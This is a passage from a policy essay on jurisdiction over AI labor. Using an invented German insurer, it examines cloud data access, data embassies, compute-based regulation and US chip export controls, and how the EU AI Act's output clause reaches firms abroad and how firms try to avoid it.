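Latombe put similar questions to Microsoft, Google and AWS in May 2026, as chair of the hearing mentioned above. By his figures, the three have about 70 percent of the European cloud market. Microsoft France's president said under oath that the company had never handed over data from European public administrations, and had done so for private companies once in three years. AWS said it had never given the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's representative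 said the company obeys court orders in every country where it operates, and complies with about 80 percent of the nearly 15,000 requests it receives in France each year.

These answers suggest that the risk to any one customer is small, but they come from the companies themselves. Latombe doubted that anyone could publish exact numbers when American agencies can demand secrecy. For intelligence requests, Google is allowed to publish only ranges, such as 0 to 500.

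Microsoft also said that it can't hand over readable data if only the customer holds the encryption keys. This works well for stored files but less well for AI labor, because a model has to read a claim to settle it. The insurer would need confidential computing, in which the chips decrypt the data only inside a sealed area that the provider's staff can't open.

France's security agency looks at who owns the provider. Its SecNumCloud label, meant for sensitive data, is closed to American-owned companies, as Google's representative acknowledged. Google therefore supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls, and Microsoft does the same for Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up. Even if all the servers were in the same French town, the provider's ownership would determine which government can give orders to the people who run them.

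France hasn't always followed its own doctrine. In 2019 it chose Microsoft to host its national platform for health data. A later Sénat inquiry report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, found that a French host had apparently met the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The arrangement with Microsoft was supposed to last two years, but six years later the platform had not moved.

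In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, with four levels of assurance for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no American provider can legally meet the standards, because of the CLOUD Act. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, attacks the proposal on behalf of an industry association to which Google belongs. By contrast, Irion and Zuzanna Warso's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) predicts that the act will probably preserve the status quo. Both predictions could come true only if few public bodies have to buy at the strict levels. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while most of those who call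 it discriminatory are from outside the EU. The proposed purchasing rules are for the public sector, so the insurer could go on using any cloud.

| Who runs the insurer's agents, and where | Power over the place | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| US developer, in Frankfurt | Germany | United States |
| US developer, in Mumbai | India | United States |
| German provider, in Frankfurt | Germany | Germany |
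| German provider, in Virginia | United States | Germany |
| The insurer itself, with an open-weight model in Cologne | Germany | Germany |

The table leaves out branches and subsidiaries, which can bring in further countries. Germany keeps its power over the insurer in every row because the insurer's managers and license are in Germany. A move from Frankfurt to Mumbai adds India to the governments that can access the files, without removing the United States. A firm that moves its servers to escape government access would usually have more governments to deal with.

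### Data embassies

A state can agree to give up some of its power over a place, as it does for a foreign embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data center in one country under the legal control of another. Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017. It keeps copies of important state records there so that its government can keep working after an attack or an occupation. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. In 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for "virtual data embassies".

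Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law provides for three types of hub, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). In the first, a foreign government runs a data center for its own use. In the second, a company runs one under an agreement with that government. In the third, an ordinary provider hosts its customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi authorities have approved. If an agreement ended, the foreign country would have 120 days to retrieve its data, according to EnterpriseAM. The draft had not become law when the law firm CMS last reviewed it, in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

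Whether such hubs encourage arbitrage depends on who chooses the law. If Germany made an agreement with Saudi Arabia that required German law for German files, the insurer could run its agents on cheap Saudi electricity, but this would be ordinary offshoring with no legal advantage. If the customer could choose the law of any country on an approved list, the hub would work more like an open ship registry, where the host earns its fees whichever law the customer picks.

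Even then, the insurer would gain little. The chosen law would mainly replace Saudi law, which applies only because the server is in Saudi Arabia. The insurer would still have to follow the GDPR because it is established in the EU. The ordinary conditions for sending data outside the EU would also still apply to data sent to Riyadh. If an American company ran the hub, the CLOUD Act would apply as well. Saudi Arabia would still have physical power over the site, and only its promise would prevent it from cutting the electricity.

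### Which work stays

These rules restrict the location of AI labor more for some German health insurers than for others. Since 2024, Germany's statutory health insurers may process health data in a cloud only in the EU or in a few countries that the law treats as equivalent, so they can't use a cloud in Mumbai. They may be able to use one in Virginia while the Data Privacy Framework remains in force. The rule doesn't cover private insurers like the one in the example. They need only meet the GDPR's conditions and bind their suppliers to secrecy, which is required because the insurers' staff can commit a crime by disclosing a customer's medical secrets.

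EU financial rules that have applied since January 2025 also require the insurer's contracts with technology suppliers to name the countries where they process data, and suppliers must give notice before changing those countries. This is hard to reconcile with worldwide routing, although the insurer can still change the region if it does so openly.

EU law would stop Germany from going much further by itself. The GDPR forbids member states to block the flow of personal data within the EU on privacy grounds, and a separate regulation bans most national localization rules for other data. The agents can therefore move from Frankfurt to Finland, so a German localization rule would do little to protect a national levy on AI work.

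Much AI work involves no protected data. An agent that writes software for the insurer's website, or slogans for its car policies, can run anywhere. Some rules cover data that isn't about people. In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025) identified 124 such measures and judged over half likely to hinder trade. These measures may well cover a defense company's source code, but almost certainly not an advertisement for car insurance.

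A firm can also remove identifying details before sending data abroad. An agent deciding a burst-pipe claim needs the policy terms, the size of the kitchen and the repair bill, so the insurer could keep the policyholder's name and address in Cologne. Medical files are harder to anonymize, since a rare diagnosis and a small town may be enough to identify a patient. In September 2025 the European Court of Justice held that data without names isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't trace it back to anyone. How far this ruling frees an insurer from the transfer rules is unsettled.

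Two months later the Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data along similar lines. Cyrielle Chatelain, who is writing the report for Latombe's inquiry, said at the hearing that this proposal worried her more than any simplification of paperwork. If lawmakers accept the change, more claims work could leave the EU even though the transfer rules would stay the same.

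## Jurisdiction based on where the compute is

Much AI work involves no protected data, but all of it runs on chips, so a government could try to regulate AI labor through compute. Under compute-based jurisdiction, a state claims authority over AI work because the chips that run it are on its territory or because its firms supply them.

As with stored data, moving the insurer's agents from Frankfurt to Mumbai gives India authority over them because they now run there, but the United States keeps its authority over the American company that runs the machines. Lawyers call authority based on place the territorial principle. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, and Richardson and colleagues apply it to data center operators. Among projects outside the United States that reportedly involve AI, American companies operate 56 percent by investment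 value, and companies from the host country operate 19 percent.

The United States also claims authority over the chips themselves. Its foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips that factories abroad make with American technology, including Nvidia's, most of which a Taiwanese company manufactures. A German cloud company with Nvidia chips in Frankfurt has to follow American rules on where it may resell them. But as Richardson and colleagues point out, a government may need the company's cooperation or an agreement with the host country to enforce such a claim.

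### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In outline, the argument is:

1. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute.
2. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide, because they fill buildings and draw as much power as a town.
3. Officials can count chips and measure how fast they run.
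4. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a model or a data set can copy it again.
5. Few companies supply advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them.
6. A government with power over chips can therefore observe and restrict the largest AI projects.

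The argument is strong for training frontier models, but most AI labor needs far less compute. If the insurer's agents use 750,000 kilowatt-hours a year, as in the invented example of Virginia's electricity tax, they draw 86 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about 60 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Sixty chips fit in eight servers. Germany's data center register, created in 2023, covers only sites of 300 kilowatts or more, so the insurer could run its servers in a basement in Cologne without registering them. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

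The number of chips is also a poor measure of the effect on jobs. Sixty chips might replace 200 claims handlers at one company and generate images for a video game at another.

### Four points of control

A government can intervene when a company builds a data center, when a customer rents its chips, when a developer trains a model, and after chips reach their destination.

A site license is permission to build or run a data center. The government can attach conditions to it, such as paying a levy on electricity, admitting inspectors or keeping records for ten years of what AI agents did. Such records could help the 10,000 people whose medical files leaked to prove which supplier was at fault. The license would be less useful to a labor ministry, because the operator doesn't know whose work the chips are doing. Faivre and Cen note that it is hard even to separate the electricity a site uses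 for AI from the rest. A site license also covers only domestic data centers, so strict conditions give customers a reason to use data centers abroad.

Customer identification covers the renting of chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies act for regulators much as banks do under money-laundering rules, by checking who their customers are, keeping records and cutting off those who break the law. A provider can probably tell from billing records and basic data on how the hardware is running whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the customer uses. The provider would need access to the customer's code and files to learn what data went into the training, or whether an agent is settling claims or writing advertisements.

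Tax offices could make the most use of these records. A tax on German firms' worldwide compute use fails if no one reports what the insurer's agents use in Mumbai. Indian cloud companies could report it, and the German and Indian tax offices could exchange the figures, as more than 100 countries already do with data on foreigners' bank accounts. A labor ministry could compare the reports with layoff notices. If a company's compute use rose tenfold in the same quarter that it dismissed 200 people, officials would have reason to doubt a notice that mentioned only restructuring.

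But Heim and colleagues' main proposal doesn't cover services that sell access to finished models. The insurer buys its agents that way, so the cloud company's records would list the US developer as the customer and none of the firms the developer serves. The developer would have to report its customers too. The United States began to build a reporting system of this kind under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, starting with foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

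A training threshold puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts around 20 models above that line at the end of 2024. A legislature could use the same line to decide which developers are liable without fault, or which ones owe a special profit tax. The threshold would be of little use in labor law, because it depends on how a model was trained, and any company may use the model for any job. A model trained with far fewer operations may also be good enough to settle insurance claims for burst pipes.

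Officials can check where chips are by sending inspectors, by asking owners to declare the location, or by timing a chip's reply to a signal. The signal comes from a server at a known place, and the chip signs its reply. Given the speed of light in optical fiber, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, provided that nobody has tampered with the chip. A server in Frankfurt could confirm that a chip isn't in Mumbai but not whether it is in Germany or France. Tax offices could use these checks when a corporate group counts servers toward the exclusion in the global minimum tax, since the servers must be in the country where the group claims the exclusion. The checks wouldn't help with liability or labor law, because the person using the chip may be anywhere.

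### Hard cases

Suppose the insurer's model queries run in India, its code runs in the United States and its policy records stay in Cologne. If each country claims authority over the whole job, the insurer faces three sets of rules for a single claim about a flooded kitchen. A treaty could divide authority in proportion to compute, but the model queries use nearly all the compute, so India would have most of the authority over a claim that otherwise has nothing to do with India. Authority over suppliers is simpler as long as one American company runs everything, but if a French company hosts the code, both France and the United States have authority.

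Jobs that change region every hour are easier to tax than to regulate. If the insurer's agents spend six hours a day on German servers, the hypothetical 20 percent levy raises 100,000 euros a year instead of 400,000. The provider has the records, and a tax office needs only the yearly total. In a liability case, a court would need to know where the job was running at the moment of the mistake. A refusal sent at two o'clock might fall under Finnish law and an identical one sent at three under Spanish law, although neither the insurer nor the policyholder chose either country.

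None of the four tools can reach models that run on laptops. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop, so no cloud company or large data center is involved. But a laptop is usually in the same place as its user. If a supervisor in Cologne uses one to settle claims, German law still covers her and her employer.

Companies have begun to try putting data centers in orbit, but jurisdiction over a satellite is easier to determine than jurisdiction over a computing job that changes region every hour. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the country that registers it, whichever country it is flying over. Only a country that takes part in the launch can register the satellite, so the operator has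 fewer countries to choose from than a shipowner does. The agent's output also has to come down through a ground station, which the country where the station is located can license. The space treaty on damage covers physical harm, such as a satellite falling on a house, so a wrong decision by an agent in orbit would still raise the ordinary questions of liability.

### American export controls

The United States has used compute-based jurisdiction more than any other country, though for national security rather than to protect workers or tax revenue. Since October 2022 it has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. At first, the ban covered chips but not computing time. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity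 isn't an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips for Shanghai could therefore rent the same chips in Malaysia.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese firms computing power from the region. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported from its territory, and says it won't allow itself to be used to get around export controls.

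This is the clearest case so far of companies moving AI work abroad because of a law. They had a stronger reason to move than most firms would, since they couldn't legally get the best chips at home, whereas the insurer would move to save a few hundred thousand euros. Technical difficulty probably wouldn't stop other firms, because these companies moved training, which is harder to relocate than claims handling.

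In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled where advanced chips went worldwide. Germany and 17 other close allies could have bought freely. Most other countries, including India and Malaysia, would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for approved cloud companies. An approved American cloud company would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one of the capped countries. At the insurer's invented ratio of 60 chips to 200 handlers, 50,000 chips could do the work of about 165,000 people. The rule would have limited how much AI labor could move to India, but it wouldn't have stopped the insurer from moving.

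Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the administration formally removed most of the rule, including controls on exporting the weights of some models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. Sellers now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China or another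 country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, or about 760 H100 chips. The rule adds together the compute of data centers that share workloads, so operators can't stay below the limit by spreading work over several sites. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the buyer is American.

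The new rule still depends on American control over chips, but it applies based on where the customer is headquartered. The Commerce Department had found that a rule based on the chip's location was too easy to avoid by renting chips. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI labor through compute would probably come to the same conclusion.

The limit restricts AI training more effectively than AI labor. A Chinese insurer with the same agents as the German one would use about 60 chips. A data center in Malaysia could therefore serve a dozen such insurers, which once employed 2,400 claims handlers in total, before anyone needed a license.

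Congress may go further. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that three export-control bills were to be added to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law.

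| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Requires licenses for chips used to serve companies from China and other embargoed countries on a large scale | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 |
| Remote-access bill by Representative Michael Lawler | Extends export controls to remote access | Passed the House |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access and lets Congress block other licenses | Cleared to join the defense bill |
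| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Cleared to join the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and presses allies to do the same | Cleared to join the defense bill |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced in June 2026 |

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose the method of checking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March draft that would accept "periodic" audits, and objects that owners could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal training, but the objection is a good one, and surprise visits would address it. Manufacturers disagree about whether tracking by signal is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry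 Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him it could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors.

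Smugglers have evaded chip export controls even though there are only a few chip suppliers to watch. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An ordinary employer has less to gain from smuggling than a Chinese AI developer does, but no government would work as hard to catch one. American law also authorizes export controls for national security and foreign policy, so the Commerce Department could hardly make a chip license depend on how the buyer treats its workers unless Congress changed the law.

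### Objections

Developers can get under a training threshold without making a weaker model. Suppose a model would take 3 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, three times the EU's line. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that building on an existing model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, which would bring this one down to 3 × 10^24. One way to do this is distillation, in which the new model learns from the old one's answers. A developer can also train the model less and let it compute for longer when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for answering can replace about 99 percent of the training compute, but this is expensive for routine work. If the insurer's machines cost 600,000 euros a year, using a hundred times as much compute would raise that to 60 million, five times the old payroll. These compute estimates are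 rough, because most come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Legislators can fix some of this. Pistillo and Villalobos would account for the savings when calculating a model's total compute, and would count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, once it uses more than 15 percent of the original compute. A California law of September 2025 already counts fine-tuning. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and can also single out a model below it. These changes keep the threshold useful for finding the most powerful models. They do much less for AI labor, because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute, so a model below any such threshold will eventually be able to do a given job.

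Countries without compute have a different complaint. If authority over AI agents depended on hosting the chips, Kenya would have none over agents that replaced call center workers in Nairobi, while the United States, with two-thirds of the world's AI data center capacity, would have authority over most AI labor worldwide. American control over suppliers would widen the imbalance. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a world divided into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. By the Oxford count of cloud regions, about 24 countries would be in the North, 9 in the South and 160 in the Desert.

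These countries could build their own data centers, but this is expensive, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) argues that compute has the heaviest physical footprint of anything a country needs for its own AI. It may not give them control either, since a foreign company often runs the building and the chips remain subject to American rules. A better option is for host countries to agree to enforce the rules of the countries where AI agents are used. Heim and colleagues think that oversight through cloud companies has to be international, because AI work would otherwise move to countries with less oversight. They also think that other governments will join only if the system meets their concerns. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule suggests that allies won't accept a system that the United States designs alone.

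The most serious objection to a compute rule is that it often puts the wrong country in charge. If AI agents running in Mumbai wrongly refuse a German policyholder's claim in Leipzig, India would have to pay for supervising the agents and risk driving the data center away, while the policyholder would get the benefit of that supervision. India would have little reason to be strict. This is why each country relaxes a server-based rule in the earlier model of two countries competing for AI business.

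The best answer is to let German law decide who is responsible and use compute only to help enforce it. The small foreign vendor that couldn't pay 5 million euros for the leaked medical files reopened a month later under another name. If its cloud provider had to identify its customers and their owners, the victims' lawyers could find out that the same people owned both companies. A court with authority over the provider could order it to hand over records or stop serving the vendor until the vendor paid. This gives cloud companies considerable power over their customers, so a vendor would need a quick way to contest a mistaken order. This approach also works only while the vendor depends on a provider under a cooperative court's authority. A vendor that needs 60 chips could buy its own or rent them from a small company elsewhere.

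## Rules that apply wherever the customer is

A country that ties its rules to the customer needs less help from the country where the chips are. A market-based rule like this applies to any firm that serves people in the country, wherever the firm or its servers are. German VAT on AI services works this way, as does the customer-based safety rule in the earlier model of Germany and France, under which no business moved. The insurer could escape such a rule only by giving up its German customers.

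### Who the EU AI Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, providers develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers use the systems in their work. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that sells a system in the EU and any deployer in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

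Lawmakers wrote this output clause to stop firms from getting around the act. Recital 22 describes a firm in the EU that hires a firm outside it to do work with a high-risk AI system. The contractor processes the data abroad and sends back only the result, so nobody sells or uses the system in the EU. Without the clause, a Frankfurt bank could have its loan applicants scored in Lagos by a system the act didn't cover.

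The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article refers to output that is used there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) says the difference matters because, on a literal reading of the article, a firm could fall under the act without knowing that its output had reached Europe. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not bring a foreign provider under the act, and a foreign deployer is covered only if it foresees that people in the EU will use the output. The guidelines concern only the act's transparency duties and don't bind the courts.

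Bartylla notes in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the output clause covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build many different systems. If a contractor in Manila builds an agent on a model that its developer doesn't offer in Europe, the clause can apply to the contractor but not to the model's developer.

Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they offer a high-risk system or, in most cases, a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative accepts a written mandate, serves as a contact for regulators, keeps the technical documents for them and has to resign if the provider breaks the act. But a firm that only sends output into the EU never offers its system on the EU market, so on the act's wording it probably doesn't need a representative, even though regulators will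 find this kind of firm the hardest to reach.

Some of the act's main duties haven't started yet. Bans on the most harmful uses have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including the transparency duties, took effect on August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and published their first standard for high-risk systems that month.

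### A report from Manila

The act covers the insurer because it uses AI in Germany, and the US developer because it sells there. Moving the agents to Mumbai doesn't change that. But the act requires little of either company in this case. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place claims management outside the high-risk list, even for health insurance, because the system checks whether a claim is valid and doesn't assess how risky a person is to insure. Home insurance isn't on the list at all. If the agent talks to the woman in Leipzig about her kitchen, the developer must design it so that she learns she is dealing with AI. The act's right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it wouldn't help her find out why the agent refused her claim.

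The insurer would have more obligations if its agents also set premiums for health policies, a use the draft lists as high-risk. Software that ranks the ten supervisors by performance would also count as high-risk. From December 2027, both uses would need human oversight and records.

Suppose the insurer pays a contractor in Manila to assess applicants for health insurance. The contractor's AI agent writes a report on a man in Leipzig and recommends a higher premium. An employee in Manila corrects two sentences and emails the report to Cologne, where the insurer follows the recommendation. Does the act apply to the contractor?

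The contractor is a deployer because it chose the system and decided how to use it. It also knew where the report was going, so the case is close to the one in the recital. The employee's editing makes the case harder, because the contractor could say that Cologne received her report and not the agent's. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at firms in four African countries, notes that the act has no detailed test of when someone "uses" an output and that there is little official guidance on output that passes through human reviewers. It argues that human review doesn't necessarily take an output outside the act, since people may still use an output that informs or supports a decision.

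That seems right for this report, because the recommendation came from the agent and reached Cologne unchanged. The contractor would have a better case if the employee had interviewed the applicant, read his medical file and reached her own conclusion, with the agent's draft as one source among several. A German regulator would have to ask for the agent's draft, or for the time the employee spent on each report, to tell the two situations apart.

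Whether the rules apply depends on both the report's subject and how it reaches Germany. If the agent had assessed a burst pipe, its output would still be used in Germany, but none of the high-risk rules would apply. If a client in Singapore had ordered the report and later forwarded it to Germany without the contractor's knowledge, the contractor would probably have no duties, at least on the Commission's reading.

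Outsourcing may change whether the insurer itself counts as a deployer. The European Commission says that a company which merely commissions an advertisement, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. An insurer that orders reports without asking about AI use could argue the same, which would leave the contractor, with no office in Europe, as the only deployer. The insurer's gain would be limited, because EU insurance law keeps it fully responsible for outsourced work. A company in a less regulated business would gain more from not asking.

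### Ways around the act

Yew and colleagues sort these arrangements and other ways of avoiding the act into three tiers, according to whether a firm stays outside its scope, claims an exemption or moves into a more lightly regulated category. They expect firms to use these tactics because complying could cost an estimated 400,000 euros or less for some systems, while fines for breaking the law can reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue. Most of their cases are predictions, since the act was new when they wrote.

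| Tier | Route | Does it depend on place? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Adding a person or simple software so that the system no longer seems to count as AI | No |
| Scope | Running the AI abroad and sending only a person's decision, or an ordinary program's result, into the EU | Yes |
| Scope | Moving servers or training out of the EU | Yes |
| Exemption | Labeling commercial work as research, or a restricted model as open source | No |
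| Category | Presenting a high-risk product as a general-purpose one, or keeping a model's test scores or training compute low | No |
| Category | Arranging contracts and technical changes so that another company counts as the provider | No |

Moving servers achieves little by itself. Passing the AI's output through a person or an ordinary program abroad is more promising. In one of Yew and colleagues' examples, AI models outside the EU label the speech, sounds and pictures in a video, and a simple program merges the labels into one. Only the merged label goes to Europe, where it helps people search for videos. The firm can then make the same argument as it could if it used a human editor abroad.

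The other routes work as well in Cologne as in Manila, so a rule tied to the customer pushes firms away from jurisdictional arbitrage and toward categorical arbitrage, in which they relabel what they do. Yew and colleagues compare this with how seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops, by using radiation and chemicals to create mutations that the rules didn't cover.

They recommend that lawmakers state clearly that adding a person or simple software doesn't take an AI system out of scope, and consider requiring independent risk assessments in place of the firms' own. The 2026 amendments did not change the output clause.

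### Firms with nothing in Europe

Clearview AI shows that a law can apply to a foreign company and still have little effect on it. The New York company collected billions of photographs from the internet, including many of Europeans, and sells a face search mainly to American police. The GDPR, like the AI Act, applies to some companies outside the EU, including those that monitor the behavior of people in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, and France added 5.2 million the next year when the company didn't comply. The Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and has largely ignored these decisions. Italy also ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU, but that order is as hard to enforce as a fine.

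Clearview fought a British fine of 7.5 million pounds. In 2023 a tribunal canceled the fine because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work lies outside the data protection rules. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that a private company doesn't share its customers' exemption, and that its service can relate to monitoring even if the customers do the watching. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal was to hear the case in October 2026 (Crane 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police doesn't exempt a company (Rijo 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview replied that its technology doesn't monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt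 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

Even if Britain won completely, it would still have trouble collecting the money in New York. Clearview harms people in countries where it earns almost nothing, so those countries have little income to cut off. They can punish local customers, as Sweden did in 2021 when it fined its own police for using the service. In October 2025, Schrems's organization filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

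Italy had leverage over DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, because DeepSeek wanted Italian users. In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator asked what the company did with their data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Two days after its request, the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The regulator didn't need to seize anything in China. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to review whether to keep offering the app in Germany.

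Blocking an app may not stop people from using its model. DeepSeek's website reportedly stayed open to many Italians, and anyone could still download its open-weight models and run them in Italy. Running them locally would solve the privacy problem but not a tax or labor problem.

The insurer's developer is more like DeepSeek than Clearview, because it earns 500,000 euros a year from one German customer, and a German regulator could order that customer to stop using the agents. The contractor in Manila also depends on payments from Cologne. Market-based rules work well against firms that want to be paid by someone in the country, so they cover most AI labor that a German company buys directly.

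### The Brussels effect

Some companies follow EU rules everywhere, even where no law requires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and set out five conditions for it. A jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make strict ones. It must also regulate something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors can take elsewhere. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard worldwide than to treat each market differently, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

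If all five conditions held for AI labor, a strict European rule could protect people in Ohio too, and companies would have less reason to look for a lenient country. The EU has a large market, and its policyholders can't relocate. Whether it can enforce its rules is less certain, because national authorities have been slow to prepare.

Non-divisibility is the condition that AI services most clearly fail. A chemical company may not want to run two production lines, but an AI developer can change its software to vary a service by country. In a hypothetical example, European rules require extra records and checks that cost the developer 50,000 euros a year per customer, and it has ten customers outside Europe. Following the rules everywhere would cost 500,000 euros a year more than following them only in Europe. If a separate European version costs 100,000 euros a year to maintain, the developer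 will keep two versions.

Companies already split their services this way, as Facebook did when it moved users out of reach of the GDPR. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, under a license that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that can process images. The restriction did not apply to end users of products built on those versions, so an American company could still build such a product and sell it to Europeans.

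Rules on training are harder to follow in one market only. A developer that has to test a large model for dangerous abilities, or remove certain material from its training data, would have to train a second model to avoid doing so for other markets, which could cost more than complying everywhere. The Brussels effect is therefore more plausible for rules on the models behind AI labor than for rules on how firms use them. But most of what governments might want to regulate about AI labor is how it is used.

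### Work that the buyer never sees

All the rules so far assume that a customer receives something from the AI, but often she doesn't. Suppose a factory in Turkey makes the pump that dries the kitchen in Leipzig. AI agents draw its parts, choose the suppliers and do the factory's accounts, replacing 30 office workers. The pump has to meet EU safety standards, and the manufacturer is liable in the EU if it injures someone. But the AI Act's output clause would hardly apply, because only the pump arrives in Germany and not the output of an AI system. A German pump maker that uses the same agents would owe German taxes on them and might have to negotiate with a works council.

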